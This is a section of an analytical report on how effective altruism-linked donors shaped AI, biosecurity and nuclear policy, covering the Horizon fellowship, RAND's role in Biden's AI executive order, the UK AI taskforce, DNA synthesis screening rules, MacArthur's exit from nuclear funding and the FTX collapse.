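People from CSET also set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then helped recruit staff for CSET. He kept meeting people who understood the technology but had no policy experience, and found it safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he wanted to give the technical people a way into policy work.

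A fellow first takes about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. Fellows and possible hosts then interview each other, and if both agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work full time for a year or two in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept salaries well below what AI companies offer because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

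Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave nearly $3 million for the 2022 class, while Zwetsloot ran it as a consultant. Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. If the two sources' figures are comparable, the Good Ventures gift was almost two-fifths of that total.

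The programme has grown quickly. By January 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was training 35 more, its largest class so far, according to a job notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). TechCongress, an older and broader fellowship, placed 15 people in Congress that year, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Horizon's 35 are spread across Congress, agencies and think tanks, so the two programmes may have similar numbers of fellows in Congress.

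A placement does not show what the fellow changed. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers first. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the act. A senator who wants to be tough on China has good reason to ask for a fellow who knows about chips, so Banks may have hosted the fellow because he was already interested in the subject. Congress left the act out of that year's final defence bill.

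Other fellows have done work that has little to do with theories of AI. One helped run the health department's free Covid test programme. But Horizon also profiles two fellows who worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both got offers to stay in government. Campos and Schiff list export controls among the policies that the AI risk movement encourages its members to pursue, so these two fellows' work overlaps with the donors' hopes.

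### Politico's investigations

Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon brought this to public attention in October 2023. His first long article described a network of advisers whom Open Philanthropy funded through Horizon while Congress was deciding what to do about AI. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article for Fortune, counted more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and wrote that the foundation was "covertly" wielding influence.

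Bordelon established who paid the fellows and where they worked, and nobody has seriously disputed either. The word "covertly" is much harder to defend, because Horizon published the names and placements of its fellows and Open Philanthropy published its grants. When Senator Ted Cruz attacked both organisations a year later, his footnotes cited their own web pages. Still, a constituent who rang a senator's office would not have known that a foundation was paying the person who answered. That was a real failing, though more a lack of prominent disclosure than secrecy.

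Disclosure has arguably worsened since. Two of the largest gifts in Grantable's list for 2024 are $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and then recommends where it should go. The tax filing names the sponsor, so the original donor can stay anonymous.

Named critics alleged a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that Open Philanthropy wanted an AI licensing system whose requirements only a few rich companies could meet. "It concentrates existing monopolies," she said, as quoted in The New American, a right-wing magazine that retold Politico's story.

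Stretton's complaint would apply to any donor with an opinion, and answering it depends on whether Congress should accept privately paid staff at all. Raji's requires that the policy enrich the donor or the donor's friends. Moskovitz did own part of Anthropic at the time. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits from it personally, but the charity can still do more of what it considers good if Anthropic does well.

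Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for their beliefs and refuses money from donors who want a particular outcome. Hosts decide what a fellow works on. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

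Even if all of that is true, the programme can still tilt the debate. Horizon recruits people who want to work on AI and biotechnology, and effective altruism's jobs board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Readers of that board are more likely than most engineers to worry about catastrophic risk, so applicants may lean that way even if nobody asks about their views. Nobody has made the fair comparison, which is between the fellows and the other people an office could have hired.

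Effective altruists didn't invent private funding of government staff either. Winters (2022) described in *Playing Both Sides* how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. If private money in public offices is a problem, it predates Horizon and extends beyond it.

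### From RAND to the reporting threshold

In December 2023 Bordelon wrote about the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Matheny became its chief executive in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it about $16 million in 2023, in two grants for work on emerging technology. Bordelon reported that RAND staff then played a large part in writing President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023.

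Section 4 of the order required companies to tell the government when they trained a sufficiently powerful model, how they protected it, and what they found when they tested it for dangerous abilities. Until the Commerce Department chose its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also covered very large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for.

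The general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was high for its time. One of the leading AI chips of 2023 could perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, ten thousand chips would need roughly 290 days to reach the threshold, and a hundred thousand would need 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, at about a fifth of the threshold. The rule would therefore first apply to the next generation of models, which suited people who worried more about future systems than present ones.

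Days before the order was signed, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". A spokesman later described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has said that Matheny did not help write the order. Politico reported a larger contribution, saying that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that this made RAND an "influence operation", and the conservative site Liberty Nation repeated the remark. RAND replied that it exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

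Cruz set out his accusations in a letter to Matheny in September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He pointed out that Jeff Alstott, who directed a technology centre at RAND, had made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, and that all six appeared in the order six weeks later. This is the letter's most useful claim, because anyone can check it. Much of the rest is careless. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been, and described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, although he had left nine months earlier.

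| Claim | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| RAND staff advised the White House on the order | RAND's own statements | Documented |
| RAND staff wrote substantial drafts of section 4 | Politico's reporting; RAND described a smaller role | Reported, partly disputed |
| The order contains Alstott's six recommendations | Two public texts, as compared by Cruz | A match, but not proof of who had the idea |
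| Open Philanthropy's grants led RAND to propose the rules | Timing and shared views | Inferred |
| Without RAND there would have been no threshold | None | A guess |

Alstott had worked in the White House before joining RAND, and he testified while officials were already drafting. He may have been telling senators what he had told the White House, or what he knew it was already planning. The threshold also had other sources. In July 2023 a group that included researchers from GovAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a paper that gave 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example threshold. Several people in the group also had ties to effective altruism. RAND was probably not necessary, but anyone likely to write that paragraph in 2023 would probably have come from these circles, because so few other people had been thinking about how to regulate AI by the amount of computing it uses.

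The White House announced in January 2024 that companies had begun to report under the rule. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but California used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a "frontier model" in a safety law it passed later that year.

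Some of the substance came back as well. By May 2026 the administration was considering an order on government and industry cooperation that looked much like what it had thrown out (Fortune, *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies*, 2026). The models had become much more capable, which seems a likelier reason for the revival than RAND's drafting or Horizon's fellows.

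### London

This work gets less philanthropic money and more public money in Britain than in Washington. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a small think tank founded by Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, tries to improve how the British government handles extreme risks. Its backers have included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn. *Future Proof*, a 2021 report by Mercer, Dannreuther and Toby Ord, recommended that the government put someone clearly in charge of extreme risks and spend more on biosecurity and on understanding AI.

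The government published a new resilience framework in December 2022 and created a head of resilience, which resembles part of what they had asked for. But Covid-19 had by then killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, and a House of Lords committee had spent 2021 studying the same subject. A think tank that offers a ready-made plan at such a moment can shape the details of a reform that was coming anyway. That influence has some value, but it is almost impossible to measure from outside.

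Policy on AI moved much faster. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth had just written a long newspaper essay on the dangers of a race to "God-like AI". He had also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies in that race. He later wrote that when he arrived, the department had one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced models.

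He filled the gap partly with people and organisations connected to effective altruism. Paul Christiano joined the advisory board, alongside the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team (now METR) became one of the taskforce's first four partners. Another was the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had given more than $5 million the year before. The other two were Trail of Bits, a commercial security company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about technology. In October Jade Leung joined from OpenAI. She had helped lead GovAI when it was still part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

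Politico's reporters in London published their own investigation that September, in which critics said that people close to effective altruism had drawn Sunak's attention away from present harms. The staffing supports part of this criticism, and is the clearest effect of field-building in either capital. When the government wanted to test AI models for dangerous abilities in the summer of 2023, it could find hardly any experts to hire who weren't close to the movement, whose funders had paid to train or employ many of the experts available.

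It explains less about why Sunak wanted the tests. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, days before hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, so even this cause is not entirely separate. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and Sunak was looking for a subject on which Britain could lead, so he needed little persuading.

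The arrangement also avoided the objection that Stretton raised in Washington, because the British state, rather than a foundation, paid the taskforce's staff and could dismiss them. It was still awkward that Christiano was advising a body that had taken on a team from his own organisation as a partner. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and, unlike most of Sunak's other initiatives, outlived his government. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security.

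### An act of Congress on global catastrophic risk

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 should be the easiest case, because it puts the movement's favourite terms into American law. It defines global catastrophic risk much as researchers do, and limits existential risk to human extinction. Its list of hazards, which no emergency manager would have drawn up from experience, includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technology.

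The bill's sponsors had little to do with effective altruism. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican in his last year in the Senate, introduced it in June 2022 with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. They were the senior members of their parties on the committee that oversees the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Congress added the bill to the annual defence act, which Biden signed that December. The act was more than 4,000 pages long, and probably almost no member voted for or against it because of its provisions on catastrophic risk.

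Establishing who lobbied for it is harder. American lobbying disclosures list the bills a group contacted Congress about, but not who first suggested a bill or who wrote its definitions. The vocabulary appears to come from the literature on existential risk, so somebody who had read that literature must have been involved. That person could have been a lobbyist for one of the movement's groups, or a committee aide who had read *The Precipice* during the pandemic. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees changed a directive with the help of a single aide.

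Two committee leaders and a recent pandemic were enough to pass the act without effective altruism. The act's contents probably did depend on someone influenced by the field, because a disaster-planning law written in 2022 without that influence would most likely have covered pandemics, cyberattacks and hurricanes. Posner's book or Wiener's work on very rare catastrophes could have supplied much of the act's list of risks, though, and neither man came from the movement.

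The act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess these risks within a year and every ten years after that, and to plan how to keep the population alive after a catastrophe. The department turned to a research centre that RAND runs for it under a federal contract. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months late. They examined six hazards, using AI to represent emerging technology, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade because of human activity; asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions are no more likely than before.

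Open Philanthropy was by then also funding RAND, but it does not appear to have dictated the government's view of AI through this assessment. The department paid for the work, and Willis had studied homeland security risks at RAND long before the foundation's grants. The assessment also differs from what effective altruists would have written. His team treated AI mostly as a factor that could worsen other dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war, and did not rank misaligned AGI above everything else.

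The act requires the federal government to look at the six hazards again in the 2030s, whether or not anyone is worried about them then, but it provides no money to prevent them. This is a modest step, but it addresses the lapse of attention that Posner complained about more directly than any fellowship does, because a fellowship ends when its donors lose interest.

### Who is still there in 2026

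Matheny still runs RAND. CSET's large grants were due to fund it through 2025. In September of that year, Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, became CSET's interim director. According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI advisers went to universities and think tanks, and a few went to AI companies. Christiano became head of safety at the American counterpart of the British institute in 2024. The Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety". Leung rose to chief technology officer of the British institute and became the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2025.

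Horizon has survived the change of government better than its reputation would suggest. Its notice for the 2027 class, circulated by Rutgers University, lists past placements at the White House, the Commerce Department and what is now called the Department of War. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports that, by Horizon's own count, more than 90 percent of its alumni still have policy jobs. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and has close ties to effective altruism, had put the figure at 100 percent in an earlier evaluation, when far fewer people had finished the fellowship. Neither figure shows how many would have found such jobs anyway. A second Horizon programme now offers grants of up to $100,000 to people moving into AI policy, and Horizon expects to spend more than $1 million a year on them.

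Others have followed it to Washington. *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes the fellowship that GovAI ran there from June to August. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has an office downtown where a dozen or so staff have lunch on an ordinary day. One of them, Trevor Levin, became interested in catastrophic risk through Ord's *The Precipice*, published in the month that Covid-19 lockdowns began, and moved to the city to make grants in US policy. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), he describes a typical Tuesday of calls with applicants and grantees, with a couple of hours for email. People write to ask for his opinion of a proposal or whether he can recommend someone for a job.

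## Biosecurity and nuclear risk when funders arrive and leave

Open Philanthropy paid to build much of the AI policy field that the US and UK governments later hired from. Biosecurity, by contrast, already had treaties, laboratories and experienced officials when Open Philanthropy began funding it, and large foundations had supported work on nuclear risk since the Cold War. Donors have since moved in and out of both fields. In November 2022, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out a large part of the money effective altruists expected to spend.

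### Biosecurity before and after Open Philanthropy

People were working on the risk of deliberate epidemics before effective altruism began. Governments agreed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 1998. In June 2001 the centre helped run Dark Winter, an exercise in which terrorists released smallpox in American cities. The broadcaster Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) that year, and it also works on biological threats.

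Outside such organisations, interest came and went. Lentzos (2017), in *Ignore Bill Gates*, described bursts of attention to bioterrorism after incidents such as a white supremacist's purchase of plague bacteria in 1995 and the anthrax letters of 2001. Bill Gates had prompted the latest burst by warning of the threat at a security conference in Munich.

Open Philanthropy funded both the Johns Hopkins centre and NTI, and its money encouraged work on the worst cases. In 2017 the Johns Hopkins centre, by then a grantee, published a working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks", which exclude most outbreaks that health agencies deal with. Effective altruists cared most about engineered pathogens, which Ord and others thought far likelier than natural ones to end humanity. More recently they have concentrated on how AI might help someone make such a pathogen. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder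 of 80,000 Hours, wrote in a comment under *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) that even the movement's biosecurity specialists were "pretty focused" on AI.

The funder also brought in new people. Chris Bakerlee, one of its biosecurity grantmakers, had planned to run an evolutionary biology laboratory. He told Coefficient Giving that he grew worried during his doctorate because even long-shot attempts to engineer cells and viruses sometimes worked. When he got in touch, the biosecurity team was little more than Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had come from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Bakerlee joined in 2021. Early in 2026 he asked a contact about interesting people they had met at an event and heard about a master's graduate in Europe. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, he recommended several months of support so the graduate could leave their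 job and move into biosecurity. This is better evidence of counterfactual influence than most survey answers, since the graduate had a different job and had not applied for anything.

### What biosecurity experts objected to

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, thought Gates was drawing attention to the wrong threat. In 2019 she made a similar complaint about donors interested in global catastrophic biological risks. She considered such events extremely unlikely and worried that the money would lead the rest of the field to focus on them.

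Other critics think people concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus, and too little on states and organised groups. Mauroni quotes two of them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*: Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They welcome AI companies' interest in pandemics, but add that chemical weapons and germs that don't spread between people require different technical steps, so a safeguard designed around pandemic viruses may miss them. Nelson's think tank has taken money from donors close to effective altruism, so this criticism comes partly from someone with ties to the movement.

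Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that biological attacks are rare because people who want to do harm usually choose a bomb or a gun, which are cheaper and easier to control. An attacker can't control whom a virus infects, and a government that vaccinated its own people first would reveal its plans. AI researchers tend to ask whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and pay less attention to why so few people have wanted one.

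Officials who assess technology had similar doubts. Timothy Persons, chief scientist at the US Government Accountability Office, told Science|Business for *Inside Effective Altruism’s plan to stop science killing us all* (2023) that the probability of a catastrophic scenario is sometimes quite low. Armin Grunwald, who runs the German parliament's technology assessment office, considered the concern valid but said it did not guide his daily work: "We are not able in our projects to save humanity."

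Effective altruists reply with an expected-value argument. If an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. The anthrax letters killed five people, and an attack like that every month would kill 60 a year. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, though, and the few past attacks provide little evidence for or against it. The calculation also doesn't address Hersman and Nelson's argument. A state can make a dangerous pathogen more easily than a loner can, so someone worried about the worst cases has good reason to worry about states.

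The two sides disagree less about what to do. Jonas Sandbrink, an Oxford biosecurity researcher who wants safer technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, proposed that research funders use a "dual use tiebreaker" and, when choosing between projects, favour the one harder to turn into a weapon. David Winickoff, who leads work on emerging technology at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, supported many of Sandbrink's ideas but feared that talk of catastrophe would overshadow more ordinary harms.

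### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that screen DNA orders compare each one with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The biologist in Nathan and Hyams's work helped set up the consortium in 2009, before effective altruism had a name. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and revised it in 2023.

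Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made nucleic acid synthesis screening a condition of federal research money. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, required funded laboratories to buy from suppliers that screen. After revoking Biden's order, Trump told the White House science office in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether the science office had done so.

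Members of Congress continued to pursue gene synthesis screening in the meantime. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill on it. The bill would require companies to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it covers every company that sells to American customers and provides for audits and for tests in which someone tries to get a dangerous order past the screening.

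The new federal policy came out on November 5, 2026, about fifteen months late. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from approved suppliers, which must screen orders and verify customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on an article in *Science*, gives the reactions of American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards agency responsible for it had enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but pointed out that it covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), so someone could order shorter pieces from several suppliers. It also doesn't apply to buyers without federal funding.

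Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Effective altruists have funded her centre for years, and she still answered as a public health expert.

| Date | What happened to screening in the United States |
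|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Companies form a consortium; the government issues voluntary guidance |
| October 2023 | Biden's order ties screening to federal research money |
| April 2024 | The White House publishes the framework |
| May 2025 | Trump orders a replacement within 90 days |
| January 2026 | Cotton introduces a bill to cover all suppliers |
| November 2026 | The government publishes its new policy for federally funded research |

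Organisations with effective altruist money helped keep up the pressure for DNA screening. The fund Sentinel Bio published a plan in June 2026 through the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy has supported. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Attackers should be unable to tell which supplier might let an order through, and honest customers should still get DNA cheaply. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* asks Congress to extend the rules to buyers without federal money.

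The movement can't take all the credit, though. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum to bipartisan support, security incidents and an industry that wants binding rules. Companies that already pay to screen have a reason to want their competitors to do the same. Effective altruists' money probably helped most by shaping the policy's details and keeping specialists on the subject while the White House missed its deadline.

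### MacArthur's nuclear exit

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation had funded work on international security since 1984. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, recalls that nobody had a plan for the Soviet Union's loose nuclear weapons until experts at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution came up with one. He says MacArthur and Carnegie Corporation of New York were the main backers of this community.

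In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation made nuclear risk one of its four "big bets", programmes with a time limit and a review halfway through. It concentrated on the uranium and plutonium used in weapons. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation wanted a stronger international nuclear regime by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. Both goals depended on governments, but Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and relations among the nuclear powers were getting worse.

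A MacArthur director told Inside Philanthropy, in *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, that a review in late 2020 had concluded that the foundation's nuclear grants "did not offer a line of sight" to their goal. The reviewers had examined this strategy, not whether nuclear work in general was worth funding. The foundation also had a fairly new president who was reconsidering its priorities. It decided to spend another $30 million and then leave the field. According to Kalionzes and Schlater's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, MacArthur chose its last grants in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and began threatening to use nuclear weapons, and planned to make the final payments at the end of 2023.

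Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimates that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the $47 million that came from private donors each year, or about 32 percent. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and has close ties to effective altruism, cited two higher estimates, 54 percent of $51.9 million in 2018 and 45 percent of $81 million. MacArthur gave about $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or roughly $17 million a year, so the higher shares may come from counting several years' worth of grants at once.

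The loss affected people unevenly. Evaluators interviewed 68 grantees, experts and funders for the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Nearly half of the ten core organisations that MacArthur had tried to protect had found some replacement money, but most of the ten worried about whether they could carry on as before. MacArthur had also spent $5.5 million on bringing new and more diverse people into the field. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Most of the people who had led the field for decades kept their positions.

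Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Nobody seems to have counted the departures, so it is hard to say whether she was right. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that the nuclear programme left its grantees in the most acute trouble of all the programmes MacArthur has been closing. Gross's *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* describes fewer openings for young specialists in 2026 and a loss of the skills that arms control treaties used to keep in demand. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired that February.

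Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* attributes the funding crisis partly to a shortage of new ideas and new people that predated it. Lack of money makes both problems worse, because organisations that are cutting staff seldom risk hiring newcomers.

### How much the new donors replaced

Longview entered the field because MacArthur was leaving it, and hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants for more than a decade. Toma expected Longview to give around $10 million a year, which would have left a gap of only $5 million. Longview had been more cautious, saying it could spend that much if its staff found good enough projects. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank.

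The gap still looked large in 2024, when Todd wrote that nuclear security was getting "almost no funding" from effective altruists and perhaps $30 million a year from all donors. Subtracting MacArthur's $15 million from Toma's $47 million leaves $32 million, which is close to Todd's figure for all donors.

In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York launched a joint fund with Longview, Founders Pledge, the foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. They pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). The first grants came in January 2026. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications. *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), which Carnegie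 published the same day, lists Carnegie's own payments, so the two lists together show who paid for what.

| Money for nuclear risk | Amount |
|---|---|
| MacArthur, average year, 2015–2020 | About $17 million |
| Carnegie, grants announced in January 2026 | $8.2 million |
| Joint fund, first round | $5.4 million |
| Carnegie's part of that round | About $3.0 million |
| All the other donors' part | About $2.5 million |

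More than half of the joint fund's first round therefore came from Carnegie, which had been funding nuclear work since 1983. Founders Pledge contributed about $40,000 to one project. Its own catastrophic risk fund gave away nearly $1.7 million in 2025, but its *GCR Fund Impact Report* shows that only about $690,000 went to projects mainly about nuclear weapons. More went to AI. The fund had almost $7.5 million unspent that December.

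These figures are a minimum for the new donors, because Longview also makes nuclear grants outside the joint fund, but the money announced so far is well short of what MacArthur used to give. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the promising proposals in the first round came to more than $68 million, so the donors funded only about 8 percent of that amount. Campaigners estimate that the nuclear powers spent $118.8 billion on their weapons in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026).

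The newcomers also had different priorities. MacArthur's last grants went partly to challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence and to managing the risks of new nuclear power stations. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* argues that donors should mainly try to limit the damage from a nuclear war, because the largest wars would be disproportionately worse than small ones. It recommends work on what happens after the first weapon goes off ("right of boom"), such as how to keep the war from escalating.

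Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon. If that happens, there is a 30 percent chance of an all-out war that kills a billion people, and otherwise a million die. The expected death toll is about 30 million. Halving the chance of first use saves about 15 million lives in expectation, and halving the chance of escalation saves almost as many. If most donors already work on preventing first use, an extra dollar may save more lives when spent on preventing escalation.

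That conclusion holds only if grants can influence escalation, and Founders Pledge admits that funders often "simply do not know what would work best". People who want to abolish nuclear weapons also worry that planning to keep a nuclear war small makes leaders readier to start one. Founders Pledge nevertheless put $400,000 into a project on ending nuclear wars that its own researcher had helped the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis design. Carnegie is helping to fund related work on how limited strikes escalate, so the interest is no longer confined to effective altruists.

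Open Philanthropy could have filled the whole gap. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that it could double all private spending on nuclear risk with little effect on its budget. Todd guessed that AI and engineered pandemics were still more pressing. He added that Open Philanthropy had too few staff to take on a new field with smaller grants, and suggested medium-sized donors instead. Open Philanthropy did make a grant towards Longview's nuclear grantmaking.

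The same reader thought the movement underrated nuclear war because it looked mainly at immediate extinction. Ord replied that he had also counted the collapse of civilisation. He had put collapse at roughly ten times as likely as direct extinction but assumed a 90 percent chance of recovery, so including it only doubled his estimate. He had not counted how being on the brink of nuclear war might make other disasters more likely. Anyone who thinks recovery is less certain, or who cares mostly about the hundreds of millions of deaths, would rank nuclear war higher.

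### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, said he had become rich to give his money away. Science|Business cites Todd's 2021 calculation that effective altruism had $46 billion available, about a third of it from Bankman-Fried. Nearly all of this was money donors had not yet given. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February 2022 under Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky's former housemate, and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, citing Reuters, puts the fund's grants at $132 million.

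FTX ran out of money that November. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on November 10, the day before the bankruptcy, saying they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites one unnamed source for an estimate that about $90 million in promised money would never be paid. It isn't clear how much of the $132 million had reached anyone, since at least one organisation on the fund's website had already asked it to remove the grant. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and Our World in Data, which publishes statistics, had both noticed warning signs and not gone ahead with funding.

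The losses went beyond the Future Fund. Building a Stronger Future, another of Bankman-Fried's foundations, had promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million to report on pandemics and bioterrorism. Fortune (2022) reported that ProPublica had received the first instalment and that the other two were on hold. Projects on pandemic preparedness, diagnostic tests and coronavirus vaccines also lost expected money, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a *Science* article. Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group that Bankman-Fried's brother ran, lost its main backer.

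The Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its mind about AI risk, but the contest ended when the fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller one in 2023, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but raised its standard for new longtermist grants because the movement now had less money. Some groups had to consider repaying their grants. The Alignment Research Center chose to return $1.25 million, and the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism repaid almost $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. The estate also used FTX's stake in Anthropic to help repay creditors.

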